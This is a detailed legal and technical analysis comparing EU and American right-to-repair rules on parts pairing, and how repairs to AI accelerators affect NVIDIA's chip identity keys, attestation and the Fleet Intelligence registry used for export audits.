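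The rule against impeding repair applies only to products in the directive's annex. These are washing machines, dishwashers, refrigerators, tumble dryers, electronic displays, welding equipment, vacuum cleaners, servers and data storage products, phones and tablets, and goods with batteries for light vehicles such as e-bikes. The EU has since added domestic space heaters, but the annex does not include laptops or printers. Right to Repair Europe points out that the entry for vacuum cleaners has no effect, because the regulation it refers to contains no repair requirements.

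A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states had until July 31, 2026, to pass them. By July 30, only a handful had formally notified the Commission that they had finished, according to Right to Repair Europe. A few more had published drafts or were well advanced, but many were behind. Pinsent Masons' *Manufacturers face extra repair requirements as new legislation takes effect* (2026) reports that Germany's law took effect on July 23, eight days before the deadline.

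The delay matters because a repairer generally can't sue a manufacturer under a directive alone. In a country that hasn't yet put the directive into national law, the phone regulation already applies directly, but the directive's stronger rule on third-party parts doesn't.

Countries also have limited freedom to go further, since the directive forbids national rules that differ from its own. A government that removed the exception for "legitimate and objective factors" would probably break EU law. Governments have more choice over enforcement, but each must let at least one kind of body take action, which can be a public authority, a consumer or environmental group, or a professional organization. In some countries, a repairers' trade association may therefore be able to challenge a pairing lock, which it couldn't do under the repair laws of Oregon or Washington.

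### Batteries from February 2027

The EU's clearest rule against pairing concerns batteries. From February 18, 2027, under Article 11(8) of the Battery Regulation, manufacturers may not use software to impede the replacement of a portable battery or a light vehicle's battery with another compatible one.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines to facilitate the harmonised application of provisions on the removability* (2025) name parts pairing as an example of what the EU's battery removability rule forbids. In the example, the device rejects a replacement battery, or the battery loses some of its functions until the manufacturer's software pairs it remotely. A battery counts as compatible if it is safe and lets the device operate as intended, so it can come from another manufacturer. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the rule differently.

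Software may still communicate with a battery to keep it safe and working properly. A device may show a notice that the battery isn't original, as long as the notice doesn't affect how the device or battery works or "the user experience". The user experience condition could be stricter than the American rules, which forbid only misleading warnings. A truthful notice in the settings would easily meet it, but one that keeps reappearing on the lock screen might not.

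Phone makers must follow the battery rule as well as the duty to provide pairing software, so providing the software isn't enough to satisfy the battery rule. The phone regulation also requires smartphones to show owners the battery's age, charge cycles and state of health. Hiding these figures after a battery swap, as the iPhone 14 did, would be very hard to justify on a phone first sold after February 2027. Apple's later policy of showing unverified figures with a caveat looks much safer legally.

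In July 2026 the Commission adopted exemptions for products whose batteries are difficult or dangerous for owners to remove. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.7.2026 on supplementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1542* (2026) covers the following:

- some smartwatches and other wearable devices
- rechargeable electric toys, until July 31, 2030
- wireless food thermometers
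- equipment for explosive atmospheres
- devices worn on the body that inject medicine
- roof-mounted tracking equipment on farm and construction machines

Manufacturers can design these products so that only independent professionals can replace the battery, if safety requires it. The exemptions don't change the software rule, so a smartwatch maker may seal the case but can't program the watch to reject a compatible battery that a repairer installs.

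### A replaced display in Europe and America

The phone model in the American comparison went on sale in March 2026. If a German repair shop replaces the display on one in April 2027, the result depends on where the replacement display comes from.

If the shop buys a new original display, the phone may withhold some functions until the shop pairs the display, and the manufacturer must supply the pairing software within three working days of a request. In American states with pairing bans, the phone must not lose functions because of pairing, even if the shop has requested nothing.

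If the display comes from a broken phone of the same model, the German shop is probably entitled to the same software. If another company made the display, the shop would do better to rely on the German version of the Repair Directive, and the manufacturer would try to justify the restriction. The laws of Oregon, Colorado and Washington include no such general defense.

| | EU phone regulation | EU Repair Directive | American pairing bans |
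|---|---|---|---|
| New original display | Pairing allowed, but repairers and owners must get the software | No impeding repair without justification | No blocking or loss of function through pairing |
| Used original display | Probably the same | Protected if lawful and fitted by an independent repairer | Same as a new original |
| Third-party display | Uncertain | Protected if lawful and fitted by an independent repairer | Same as a new original, if it works |
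| Warning about the display | No specific rule | No specific rule, but misleading claims may break consumer law | Misleading warnings restricted |

The European method works best when a part needs something only the manufacturer has, such as calibration data or a signature from its servers. The American ban on reducing function doesn't provide these by itself, so the American laws also require manufacturers to share repair tools. The American method is better for third-party parts and for shops that can't wait three days. It also gives the manufacturer less control, because a part that works without pairing needs no request, registration or server.

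The EU's rules also cover some phones that the American bans don't cover. The duty to provide pairing software began in June 2025 for models already on sale, so it appears to cover an iPhone 16 that Apple was still supplying to European shops then. The iPhone 16 is too old for the bans in all three states.

### What the rules require for servers

The Repair Directive's annex lists servers, but this helps data centers very little because the directive applies to goods bought by consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. It doesn't protect a cloud company that buys ten thousand servers, though it may protect someone who buys a small server for their home if it is a covered type. The rule against impeding repair doesn't itself mention consumers, so a company might argue that it applies to any server. That argument is difficult to make because the directive's opening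 article limits the whole directive to consumer purchases.

Businesses have to rely on Ecodesign Regulation 2019/424, which sets requirements for servers regardless of who buys them. According to the European Commission's *How can manufacturers ensure that the joining and other techniques do not*, manufacturers can't fasten or seal servers in ways that prevent people from removing components such as storage drives and memory for repair or reuse. The Commission wrote in the regulation's preamble that it expected this to encourage repair and upgrades by third parties.

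The regulation also covers firmware, the software built into the hardware. According to the European Commission, manufacturers must provide the latest version free or at a fair and non-discriminatory price, and the latest security update free, for periods set by the regulation. Independent maintenance companies had complained that manufacturers were using firmware to shut them out. Tomas O'Leary, founder of the Free ICT Europe Foundation, told Computer Weekly that manufacturers had restricted firmware transfers and updates to stop third-party maintenance.

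These rules don't create a right to pair parts. A technician might be able to remove a memory module and install the latest firmware, but the firmware could still reject the replacement. Unlike the phone regulation, the server regulation includes no duty to provide pairing software.

It also exempts several kinds of server. GZS's *Servers and data storage products*, a summary from Slovenia's chamber of commerce, lists large servers, fully fault-tolerant servers, server appliances and servers with more than four processor sockets among them. An AI server with two ordinary processors and eight accelerators would exceed the socket limit only if the accelerators counted as processors.

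The European Commission says the server rules are under review, and the revision could go further than the current phone rules. *Exploring the Future of Circular Economy Eco-design Requirements* (Compliance & Risks, 2025) reports that the Commission circulated a working document in early 2025 that included a ban on parts pairing and stricter requirements for spare parts and disassembly. It is less clear whether the revision would change the firmware rule. The pairing ban may not survive, since a working document is an early step, but it would matter a great deal to data centers because ecodesign rules protect business buyers as well as consumers.

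The Commission is also studying repair rules that would apply across many kinds of product. Minutes from the JRC (2026), the Commission's research service, show that campaigners at an April 2026 meeting wanted the study to focus on the availability and price of spare parts. In its *Feedback to the preparatory Study for the Setting of Horizontal Ecodesign Requirements* (2026), Right to Repair Europe welcomed the study's second draft for applying measures against pairing more broadly and explaining more clearly how the rules would treat business and consumer products.

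## How AI accelerators carry an identity and which repairs disturb it

An NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI accelerator, will run in any server built for its module type without being paired to it, even after years in a different server. But it contains an identity key, and NVIDIA now runs a service that records which accelerators are in which server. Some repairs replace the key, and others keep the key but make the record wrong.

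### From a fuse to a signed report

The identity of an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) begins as a secret key. NVIDIA writes the key into the silicon at the factory by blowing fuses, microscopic links that change permanently. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, describes how the key leads to a signed report.

1. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
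2. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, which are digital fingerprints of the code, to derive a second key pair called the attestation key.
3. A verifier, the software that checks the GPU, collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver, the software that operates the GPU, supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate.
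4. The verifier checks the chain and asks the GPU for a report of its measurements, signed with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

A firmware update changes the measurements and so, presumably, the attestation key. The identity key stays the same, so the GPU still counts as the same device in records after a technician reinstalls the firmware.

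Customers can leave the checking to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, it returns a signed result that other software can verify, and NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the result includes, such as the GPU's model and unique identifier, whether the firmware matched, and whether the certificate is still valid. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the result.

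Other companies can run the checks, but they still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's own attestation service normally forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA (Intel, 2026). Even if Intel uses a local verifier, it needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation status.

In a sample result that Intel published, the GPU's certificate expires on December 31, 9999, so the identity should outlast any repair. The certificates for the firmware's reference values expire in late 2027. NVIDIA will presumably have to renew them or supply newer firmware for old GPUs to keep passing attestation. Apple's control over calibration data creates a similar problem for old iPhones, except that a GPU that fails attestation can still function.

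Attestation support depends on the chip's generation and on the purpose. The technology comes from confidential computing, which protects a customer's data even from the company running the server. For that purpose, Intel supports attestation for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell generation. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, accepts Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide. But NVIDIA says the service provides attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and its *RPM Installation* guide limits this to systems that aren't in confidential-computing mode.

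An H100 can therefore prove its identity to a customer who uses confidential computing, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't provide attestation for the H100 or for Ampere chips such as the A100.

### From a monitoring tool to an export audit

Fleet Intelligence began as a way for data-center operators to find faults and idle machines. NVIDIA presented it as opt-in software that can read GPU data but can't change the GPUs' configuration. An agent, a small program on each server, reports temperatures, power use and errors. For newer GPUs, it also collects signed evidence and sends it to the attestation service, daily or on demand. The service is free, and NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

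On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use the tool for the Commerce Department's export audits. Once the requirement takes effect, the identities in their chips will be used for export governance.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify about export controls before a Senate committee three days after the announcement, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). On November 16, the Commerce Department had announced a remote-access rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the new rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

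Martin also interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the rules "another hurdle" for honest customers, but said the company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its sales approved. If licensing officials start to expect such promises, the tool could spread well beyond the neoclouds that NVIDIA has named.

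Attestation proves which GPU answered, but not where it was. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a Reuters report that NVIDIA's software can estimate a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with the company's servers. The estimate is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, so it may suggest that a GPU has left the country, but it can't show that it has moved to the next building. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after shipment.

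Unlike a pairing lock, the agent only reads data, so a GPU that the registry doesn't recognize keeps running. But its owner may face questions from an auditor or trouble getting the next license, which could cost a cloud company far more than a failed GPU.

### A registry organized by server

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence lists GPUs by the server they are in. According to *Get inventory report*, each entry contains an identifier for the server, its estimated location, and the serial numbers and identifiers of its GPUs. The enrollment and removal dates apply to the server as a whole. The report has no field for when a particular GPU arrived, which GPU it replaced, or where the old one went.

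If a technician replaces one of a server's eight GPUs, an auditor who compares the next report with the original shipping list will find one GPU missing from the report and a new one that isn't on the list. The auditor must then ask the operator for the repair paperwork.

In NVIDIA's *Inventory* guide, the operator enrolls a server by installing the agent and giving it a token created on NVIDIA's website. The token connects the server to a customer's account but doesn't prove who owns the GPUs. The operator also names the "compute zone", the label for the server's physical or cloud location, so the label's accuracy depends on the operator.

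An operator can give auditors a copy of the inventory signed by NVIDIA. NVIDIA says the signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the data was correct. For an H100, the serial number comes from software on the customer's server, and a dishonest customer could probably falsify it. This would be much harder with a Blackwell GPU, because the attestation result includes an identifier backed by the GPU's key.

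Some errors come from software bugs rather than tampering. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation describe one bug that gave duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, and another that stopped the agent from sending a server's initial inventory if the management software couldn't detect one of its GPUs. NVIDIA fixed the second bug by having the agent report only the GPUs it can detect. That is sensible for monitoring, but a GPU that has failed may now look the same in the inventory as one that somebody has removed.

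### The repairs one by one

The effect of a repair depends on where the key is stored. In most large AI servers, the GPU and its memory share a package, which is mounted on a module, a small circuit board that also holds power components. Typically, eight modules plug into a baseboard, which connects to the motherboard that holds the server's CPUs.

Replacing a fan, power supply or cable does not affect the key or the record. Neither does replacing a power component on the module, although that takes careful soldering.

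Memory repairs are less predictable. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA can permanently turn off a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses, so the customer can keep using the GPU instead of returning it. This repair doesn't affect the identity key, but NVIDIA had to warn customers that it changes the measurements used in attestation. Several older drivers didn't recognize the change as legitimate, so the repaired GPUs failed attestation. NVIDIA told customers to update the driver and said the failures didn't indicate a security breach.

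In this case NVIDIA had designed both the repair and the check, yet the legitimate repair looked like tampering. An independent workshop that makes an unfamiliar change to a GPU can't publish new reference values for it, so its customers could have the same problem and no driver update to fix it.

How hard it is to replace the memory depends on the model. The H100's memory is so closely integrated with the GPU that a workshop would find it very hard to replace separately. The L40S, an Ada Lovelace card, has ordinary memory chips soldered around the GPU, and a skilled technician can replace one. Replacing memory on either card leaves the key in the GPU.

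A workshop can also move a working GPU from a damaged board to a good one. The key moves with the GPU, but the serial number probably doesn't. According to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, its GPU management program, the serial number matches the one printed on the board. An inspector would then identify the wrong GPU by reading the label, but could identify the right one through attestation.

The usual repair in a data center is to replace the whole module, which also replaces the key because the old GPU is removed with the module. Technicians find the right module using the same identifiers that appear in the registry. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page recommends the serial number because it is easier to search for than the GPU's longer identifier.

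Replacing a baseboard leaves the keys intact if the technician moves the old modules to the new board. On NVIDIA's GB200, however, two GPUs and a CPU share a board, so replacing the board because one GPU has failed also removes the working GPU from the record.

A new motherboard doesn't change any GPU's key, but it may make the server look like a different machine. The agent reads the server's identifier from the system firmware when it enrolls, and a replacement motherboard may have a different identifier unless the technician restores the old one. The same GPUs could then appear under two servers, one of them offline. Operators can have the service remove offline servers after a set period, but removed servers still appear in inventory reports.

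| Repair | GPU's identity key | Record after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fan, power supply or cable | Intact | Correct |
| Power component on the module | Intact | Correct |
| Faulty memory channel turned off | Intact | Correct, but attestation may fail with an old driver |
| Separate memory chip replaced | Intact | Correct |
| Same GPU moved to another board | Intact | Serial number probably wrong |
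| Whole module replaced | Replaced | Old GPU missing, new one unexpected |
| Baseboard replaced, modules kept | Intact | Correct for the GPUs |
| GB200 board replaced | Replaced for both GPUs | Two GPUs missing, two unexpected |
| Motherboard replaced | Intact | Server may appear to be a new one |
| Modules moved to another server | Intact | Wrong until both servers report again |
| Whole server replaced | Replaced | Every GPU on the old list missing |

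NVIDIA has documented the memory-channel problem, but the other entries are inferences from where the key and the identifiers are stored, so tests might turn up exceptions. "Correct" refers only to the inventory, and a repaired GPU could still fail attestation for another reason.

Fleet Intelligence corrects some errors automatically, because the agent reports whatever GPUs it finds. If a technician moves a module to another enrolled server, the inventory should update fairly soon. An export license or a shipping list doesn't update automatically, so an honest operator can have an accurate inventory that doesn't match the government's paperwork.

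Other components have identities too. The ConnectX-9 network card comes with a factory certificate and has space for customers' certificates, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The switch trays that connect GPUs in a rack have their own attestation keys, which NVIDIA certifies through a separate authority for each manufacturing facility. Replacing one of these parts doesn't affect any GPU's identity, but an auditor tracking the whole rack would see a change.

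### How many repairs to expect

The best-known public figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on training the Llama 3 language models. Over 54 days, training on up to 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. If the full number of GPUs was running throughout, the annual rate is

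(148 + 72) ÷ (16,384 × 54/365) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 faults a year for every 100 GPUs.

Some faults don't require a replacement. Restarting the machine clears some of them, and NVIDIA's memory repair exists partly to avoid unnecessary returns. Meta counted interruptions rather than discarded modules, and one bad GPU could have caused several interruptions before anyone removed it. The training run was also short and used hardware that was fairly new at the time, so the rate may not hold over a GPU's whole life.

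Newer figures measure errors rather than replacements. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) studied two and a half years of records from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs. On average, an H100 had memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100, although its other critical hardware was more reliable. The paper estimated that a larger system would need about 5 percent spare capacity to cope with GPU failures. That figure reflects how much equipment is out of action at a given time, so it can't be compared directly with the 9 percent.

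For auditors, the share of faults that end in replacement matters most, and neither source provides it. At Meta's rate, the 100,000 GPUs now in Fleet Intelligence would have about 9,000 faults a year. If a tenth of these led to a new module, 900 GPUs would legitimately disappear from the inventory each year. If half did, 4,500 would disappear, or nearly 90 a week.

A smuggler who diverted 100 GPUs from a large fleet over a year could report them as failed and replaced, and the number alone wouldn't look suspicious. Auditors would need to know what happened to each failed module, and the present inventory doesn't record that.

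### Who does the repairs

Manufacturers handle many failures under warranty. A customer usually reports the fault to the company that sold the server, such as Dell, and sends diagnostic data to show that a GPU has failed. The seller or NVIDIA then supplies another module and takes back the old one. NVIDIA is well placed to keep these records accurate because it can match the returned module to its replacement.

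After the warranty ends, owners may turn to independent maintenance companies, which generally keep used parts in stock and replace whole modules. Both the failed GPU and its replacement may have had several owners by then, and NVIDIA may never hear about the swap. The maintenance company has no obvious place to record it in Fleet Intelligence, because the operator controls the account.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing NVIDIA chips that the United States had banned from export there, mainly H100s and A100s. One company in Shenzhen had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it began working on AI chips in late 2024. It was soon repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a room for 256 servers, where it could test repaired chips under the conditions of a customer's data center.

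Another Shenzhen company told Reuters that it could repair up to 200 chips a month, for about a tenth of each chip's original price. It fixed fans, circuit boards and memory faults and replaced broken parts. NVIDIA can't legally repair or replace these chips in China. NVIDIA told Reuters that only it and its approved partners could provide the service and support that customers needed, but judging by the workshops' orders, other companies seem able to provide it too.

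Together, the two companies could handle up to 8,400 chips a year. At Meta's fault rate, that would cover a year's failures among around 90,000 GPUs. This is a very loose guide to how many banned chips were in use, because the owners were describing their capacity, heavily used older chips probably fail more often, and some of the work involved only a fan.

The workshops' repairs would mostly leave the identity keys intact. A smuggled H100 with a new fan still has the key NVIDIA gave it, so attestation software could still identify it, but its owner has good reason not to run that software. NVIDIA could revoke the certificate of a chip it knew was stolen or smuggled, but the chip would still run. Fleet Intelligence also doesn't attest H100s or A100s.

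The Chinese trade also shows the limits of controlling chips by withholding repairs. A ban on official service makes a smuggled chip more expensive to run, but the workshops charged far less for a repair than a new chip cost. If NVIDIA made legitimate repairs harder to try to stop the workshops, it would mostly hurt customers who obey the rules.

### AMD's permanent lock on server processors

AMD's EPYC chips are ordinary server processors that often work alongside AI accelerators. Their Platform Secure Boot feature protects against malicious firmware, but it can also permanently tie a processor to one server maker through a binding in the silicon itself.

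An EPYC processor contains a small security processor that runs before the main cores start. The lock works as follows.

1. The server maker signs its firmware with a secret key.
2. When the processor first starts in a server that uses the feature, it blows fuses that record a fingerprint of the maker's public key.
3. At every later start, the security processor checks that the firmware carries a signature from that maker.
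4. If the signature comes from anyone else, the processor doesn't start.

Nobody can reset the fuses. Kennedy (2020), in ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*, found that Dell was using PSB. A processor from one Dell server could still work in another compatible Dell server, because both used firmware signed by Dell. It would not work in another maker's server, even one with the right socket that was otherwise compatible.

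There was a real security reason for this. Otherwise, someone could replace the motherboard's firmware with a malicious version and take control before the operating system started. With the fuses blown, the processor would not run the new firmware.

But the lock divided the second-hand market. A refurbisher with used EPYC processors now had to know which company's servers they came from, because a processor's markings don't show whether its fuses have been blown. Sellers began to label processors as locked or unlocked. Locked ones generally sell for less because fewer buyers can use them, though there is little systematic data on the price difference. Testing an unlocked processor may also lock it if the test server has the feature turned on.

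HPE, another large server maker, instead put the permanent root of trust in its own management chip on the motherboard, and that chip checks the firmware. HPE told ServeTheHome that it did not fuse its key into AMD's processors. Its servers could therefore have protected firmware while their processors remained usable elsewhere.

NVIDIA's fused key works more like a serial number that nobody can copy. It identifies the GPU without restricting where it can run, and people can correct the database that records which server it belongs in. An export-control system that fused a customer's or a country's key into each accelerator might be harder to cheat, but every lawfully resold accelerator would then have the same problem as a used Dell processor.

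## Whether repair law reaches identities on AI chips

Colorado's repair law is the American state law most likely to prevent a chip maker from fusing a customer's key into every accelerator. Its pairing ban, unlike those of Oregon and Washington, isn't limited to household products, and it protects any owner, including a company. It therefore covers data-center servers, as iFixit notes in *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections*. No court appears to have applied the ban to an AI chip, so any answer about accelerators has to rest on the act's wording.

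A chip maker might first claim the act's exemption for "industrial" equipment, a term the act doesn't define, because a building full of accelerators is industrial in scale. But the Colorado General Assembly listed the word with utility, construction, mining, forestry and road-building equipment. Courts usually interpret a vague word in a list by its neighbors, and accelerators have little in common with the other equipment listed. In 2026, manufacturers of business equipment backed a bill to create another exemption, which suggests they didn't trust this one.

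### The attempt to exempt critical infrastructure

Senators Carson and Snyder introduced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-090* (2026) on February 10, 2026, about six weeks after the state's electronics law took effect. As introduced, the bill would have exempted "information technology equipment that is intended for use in critical infrastructure". It used a federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems and assets so vital to the United States that losing them would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Cisco and IBM lobbied for the bill, according to a Wired report quoted in Techdirt's *Tech Companies Fail To Kill Colorado’s ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026).

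A Colorado Senate committee approved SB26-090 by a 5–0 vote on April 2, although 16 witnesses opposed it and only six supported it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-090* (2026) lists Cisco, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and four trade associations in favor. The opponents included iFixit, recyclers, an electronics maker and the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby. Xerox asked for amendments.

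The bill's sponsors had already discussed narrowing it, and the full Senate passed an amended version on April 16 by 22 votes to 13. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026), the amendments would let the attorney general review whether equipment qualified for the exemption. The attorney general would consider whether the manufacturer really intended the equipment for critical infrastructure, and whether it sold the equipment under contract to businesses or governments and not normally at retail. A manufacturer could appeal the decision.

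The bill failed in a House committee on April 27. According to the *Bill Summary for SB26-090* for that hearing, Representative Clifford, a sponsor, described five amendments but offered only one, which the committee adopted without objection. A motion to send the bill to the full House then lost 4 to 7, and the committee postponed the bill indefinitely.

The Consumer Technology Association made the fullest case for the bill in a letter, which the committee published with an opposing letter from Todd Bone, who spent more than 35 years repairing equipment in government data centers. The association argued that giving anyone the parts, tools and documentation for such equipment would expose it to attacks, such as malicious firmware. It said damage to communications systems could then spread to emergency services or the power grid. It also noted that the 2024 act already exempts emergency communications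 and some energy equipment.

It added that Colorado was the only one of nine states with repair laws to cover this equipment, and that the other eight had recognized the danger. The claim about the other eight is overstated, since Oregon and Washington leave out most business equipment only because their laws cover household products. Minnesota did write an exception for critical infrastructure, but iFixit complains that the law doesn't define the term.

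Opponents replied that critical infrastructure runs on ordinary equipment. Chad MacDonald, who runs a one-person IT company and supports several county jails, testified that jails, hospitals and 911 centers often use the same switches and servers as small offices. A power supply is no harder to replace in those facilities than in a small office. Stacey Higginbotham of Consumer Reports warned that people could lose the right to repair their own laptops because a government agency had bought the same model. She also described a rural water plant waiting for an authorized technician to replace a failed hard drive.

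The opponents disagreed about the federal definition. iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* called it far too broad for a consumer law. Bone thought it was narrow, but that Cisco used the term much more loosely in its marketing and would claim the exemption for ordinary office equipment. Either way, manufacturers would have had a lot of say over which products the law covered.

For laptops and office switches, the association's opponents had the better argument. The association's letter gave no example of an attack that began with a repair tool, and several security professionals testified that withholding these tools protects nobody. One of them, Matt Berninger, who had worked for the federal government's computer emergency team, argued that AI now helps attackers exploit flaws before manufacturers fix them, so operators need to be free to act without a manufacturer's permission.

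The Senate's amendment would have partly protected laptops but done little for accelerators. Manufacturers mostly sell AI servers to businesses under contract and could easily name uses in finance, energy or defense, so accelerators would probably have been among the products most likely to qualify for the bill's exemption. Because the bill failed, accelerators remain covered by the 2024 act.

### Three designs under Colorado's ban

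Suppose a data center in Colorado owns AI servers that the manufacturer first made in 2027. An independent maintenance company replaces one of the eight accelerator modules in a server with a working used module. The manufacturer's legal options then depend on how it uses the module's identity.

In the mildest design, the server reads the new identity and reports it to a registry, and the module runs normally. Colorado expressly allows manufacturers to use pairing so that equipment can "record, catalog, and display information related to repairs". This language fits an iPhone's repair history well, because the phone keeps the record and shows it to the owner. It fits a remote registry less well, because the server only sends the information and someone else's computer catalogs it. An export registry also holds locations and customers' names, which have little to do with repairs.

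A manufacturer could answer that the server records the repair when it reads the new identity, and that the act doesn't specify where the record must stay. That reading of the act is reasonable for a log of replaced modules but too broad for a record of where a chip is and who uses it.

The registry probably doesn't need the allowance for repair logs. Colorado forbids manufacturers from using parts pairing to block a working part, reduce function or show misleading alerts, and a registry that doesn't affect the module does none of these. The allowance removes any doubt about repair logs without making other records illegal.

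A registry could still be a problem if it accepts updates only from the manufacturer's technicians. After an independent repair, the module would run, but the owner might fail an audit, so few owners would hire an independent company. An owner could argue that the manufacturer was using pairing to "inhibit" repair. That argument is uncertain because the act protects the ability to install a part and enable its function, and the independent company would have done both.

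The next design lets the module run but flags it as a replacement. The server could legally report that the module is not the one it came with, because that is true, but a tampering warning would be misleading if the only change were an ordinary repair. NVIDIA's own memory repair made GPUs fail attestation under older drivers, and a carelessly worded alert could have accidentally described that legitimate repair as a security breach.

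Where the alert appears also matters, because the ban covers misleading alerts that pairing causes the equipment to display. An accelerator has no screen, though a court might count the server's management console as its display. The ban probably doesn't cover a false warning on an export official's computer, even though the owner can't dismiss it and it could hurt the owner far more than a message on a phone would.

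In the harshest design, the module won't run, or runs slowly, until someone re-enrolls it. If only the manufacturer and its partners can do that, the manufacturer clearly breaks the rule by using pairing to block a working part. If re-enrollment is free, quick and open to everyone, the manufacturer can argue that it isn't inhibiting the repair, much as Apple could for the iPhone 18 Pro's camera.

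The separate rule against reducing function is harder to avoid because it has no exception for temporary reductions. A server that runs on seven of its eight modules until the last is approved has lost an eighth of its accelerators because of pairing. A court might overlook a wait of a few seconds, but it would be less likely to overlook a wait of three days.

None of the act's exceptions clearly covers this design. The act lets manufacturers withhold tools that override an anti-theft measure set by the owner, but an owner wouldn't normally set an export lock. The act also requires makers of farm machines and powered wheelchairs to supply the means of resetting security locks, but expressly exempts makers of other digital equipment. That exemption lets a manufacturer withhold the means of resetting a lock but doesn't permit a lock that blocks a working part, though a chip maker could cite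 it as a sign that legislators accepted security locks on electronics. A manufacturer that wants to keep its reset tools private can do so and still let the module run.

The clause may matter more to the duty to share tools. If a chip maker gives authorized repairers a re-enrollment tool, it must normally offer independent companies the same tool on equally good terms, including equally fast delivery. The maker could try to avoid this duty by saying the tool resets a security lock. Owners could reply that the tool restores a repaired server to full function, which is what the general duty covers.

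### Where the definitions may fail

All of this assumes that the manufacturer's check counts as parts pairing, which Colorado defines as a manufacturer's practice of using software to identify components through a unique identifier. Almost every term in that definition could be disputed when the component is an AI chip.

A secret key in silicon isn't software, but firmware, a driver or a remote service normally checks it. The act lists "embedded software" and "firmware" separately among the things manufacturers must share. Both are more naturally read as kinds of software, though a manufacturer might argue from the separate listing that firmware isn't. Only a check built entirely from circuits, with no code, would clearly fall outside the act for not being software.

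The words "unique identifier" leave a larger gap. AMD's lock on its server processors checks which server maker signed the firmware, not which individual component is installed. The lock may therefore not count as parts pairing, even though it stops used processors from working in other makers' servers.

A chip maker could copy this design with one key for each customer or country. It could then argue that a shared key, like the code shared by printer cartridges, doesn't identify any individual component. Colorado's ban might therefore not cover the design that would damage resale most, while covering a milder one that checks each chip's own identity.

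A check on a whole product also differs from a check on a part. Suppose an accelerator card will not run until its first owner registers it. If the card itself counts as the equipment, the software is identifying a product rather than a component. If the card counts as part of a server, the owner has a much better case that repair law covers the check.

The act doesn't settle whether an AI accelerator is digital equipment or only a part of it. An accelerator depends on digital electronics and manufacturers sell it as a product, so it seems to meet the definition of digital equipment. But it is also a component of the server that holds it. The act's definition of a game console expressly includes components and its definition of digital equipment doesn't, so a manufacturer has some basis for arguing that only the server is equipment. NVIDIA would count as a manufacturer in either case, because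 the act covers companies that supply new equipment "or parts".

Whether the server or the accelerator counts as the equipment matters most for dates. Colorado's ban leaves out any equipment "manufactured for the first time" before January 1, 2026. If that date applies to the model, as seems most natural, whether the ban applies depends on which of the two models' dates is used.

| Server model first made in | Accelerator model first made in | If the server is the equipment | If the accelerator is the equipment |
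|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2025 | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| 2025 | 2027 | Outside the ban | Covered |
| 2027 | 2025 | Covered | Outside the ban |
| 2027 | 2027 | Covered | Covered |

NVIDIA was selling the H100 well before 2026, so on this reading an H100 card is not protected as a product in its own right, though an H100 module in a server model first made in 2027 might be. An owner could argue that the date applies to each unit, since every chip is manufactured for the first time only once. An H100 made in March 2026 would then fall under the ban. But on that reading, the words "for the first time" would serve little purpose except to exclude refurbished chips.

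A chip maker might also argue that a check imposed by the government isn't a "manufacturer's practice". This argument is weak if the manufacturer writes and ships the software, because the definition doesn't require the practice to be voluntary. The argument is stronger if someone else runs the check. A cloud company that programs its own systems to reject unfamiliar modules isn't using pairing as a manufacturer, and neither is an export agency that compares serial numbers with its own list. Both can use an identity the manufacturer supplied without making the manufacturer's sale of the chip illegal.

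### When federal law would override the ban

Colorado's act doesn't require manufacturers to supply parts, tools or documentation in a way that would violate federal law. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so a chip maker might rely on this exception to withhold a sensitive manual from some repairers.

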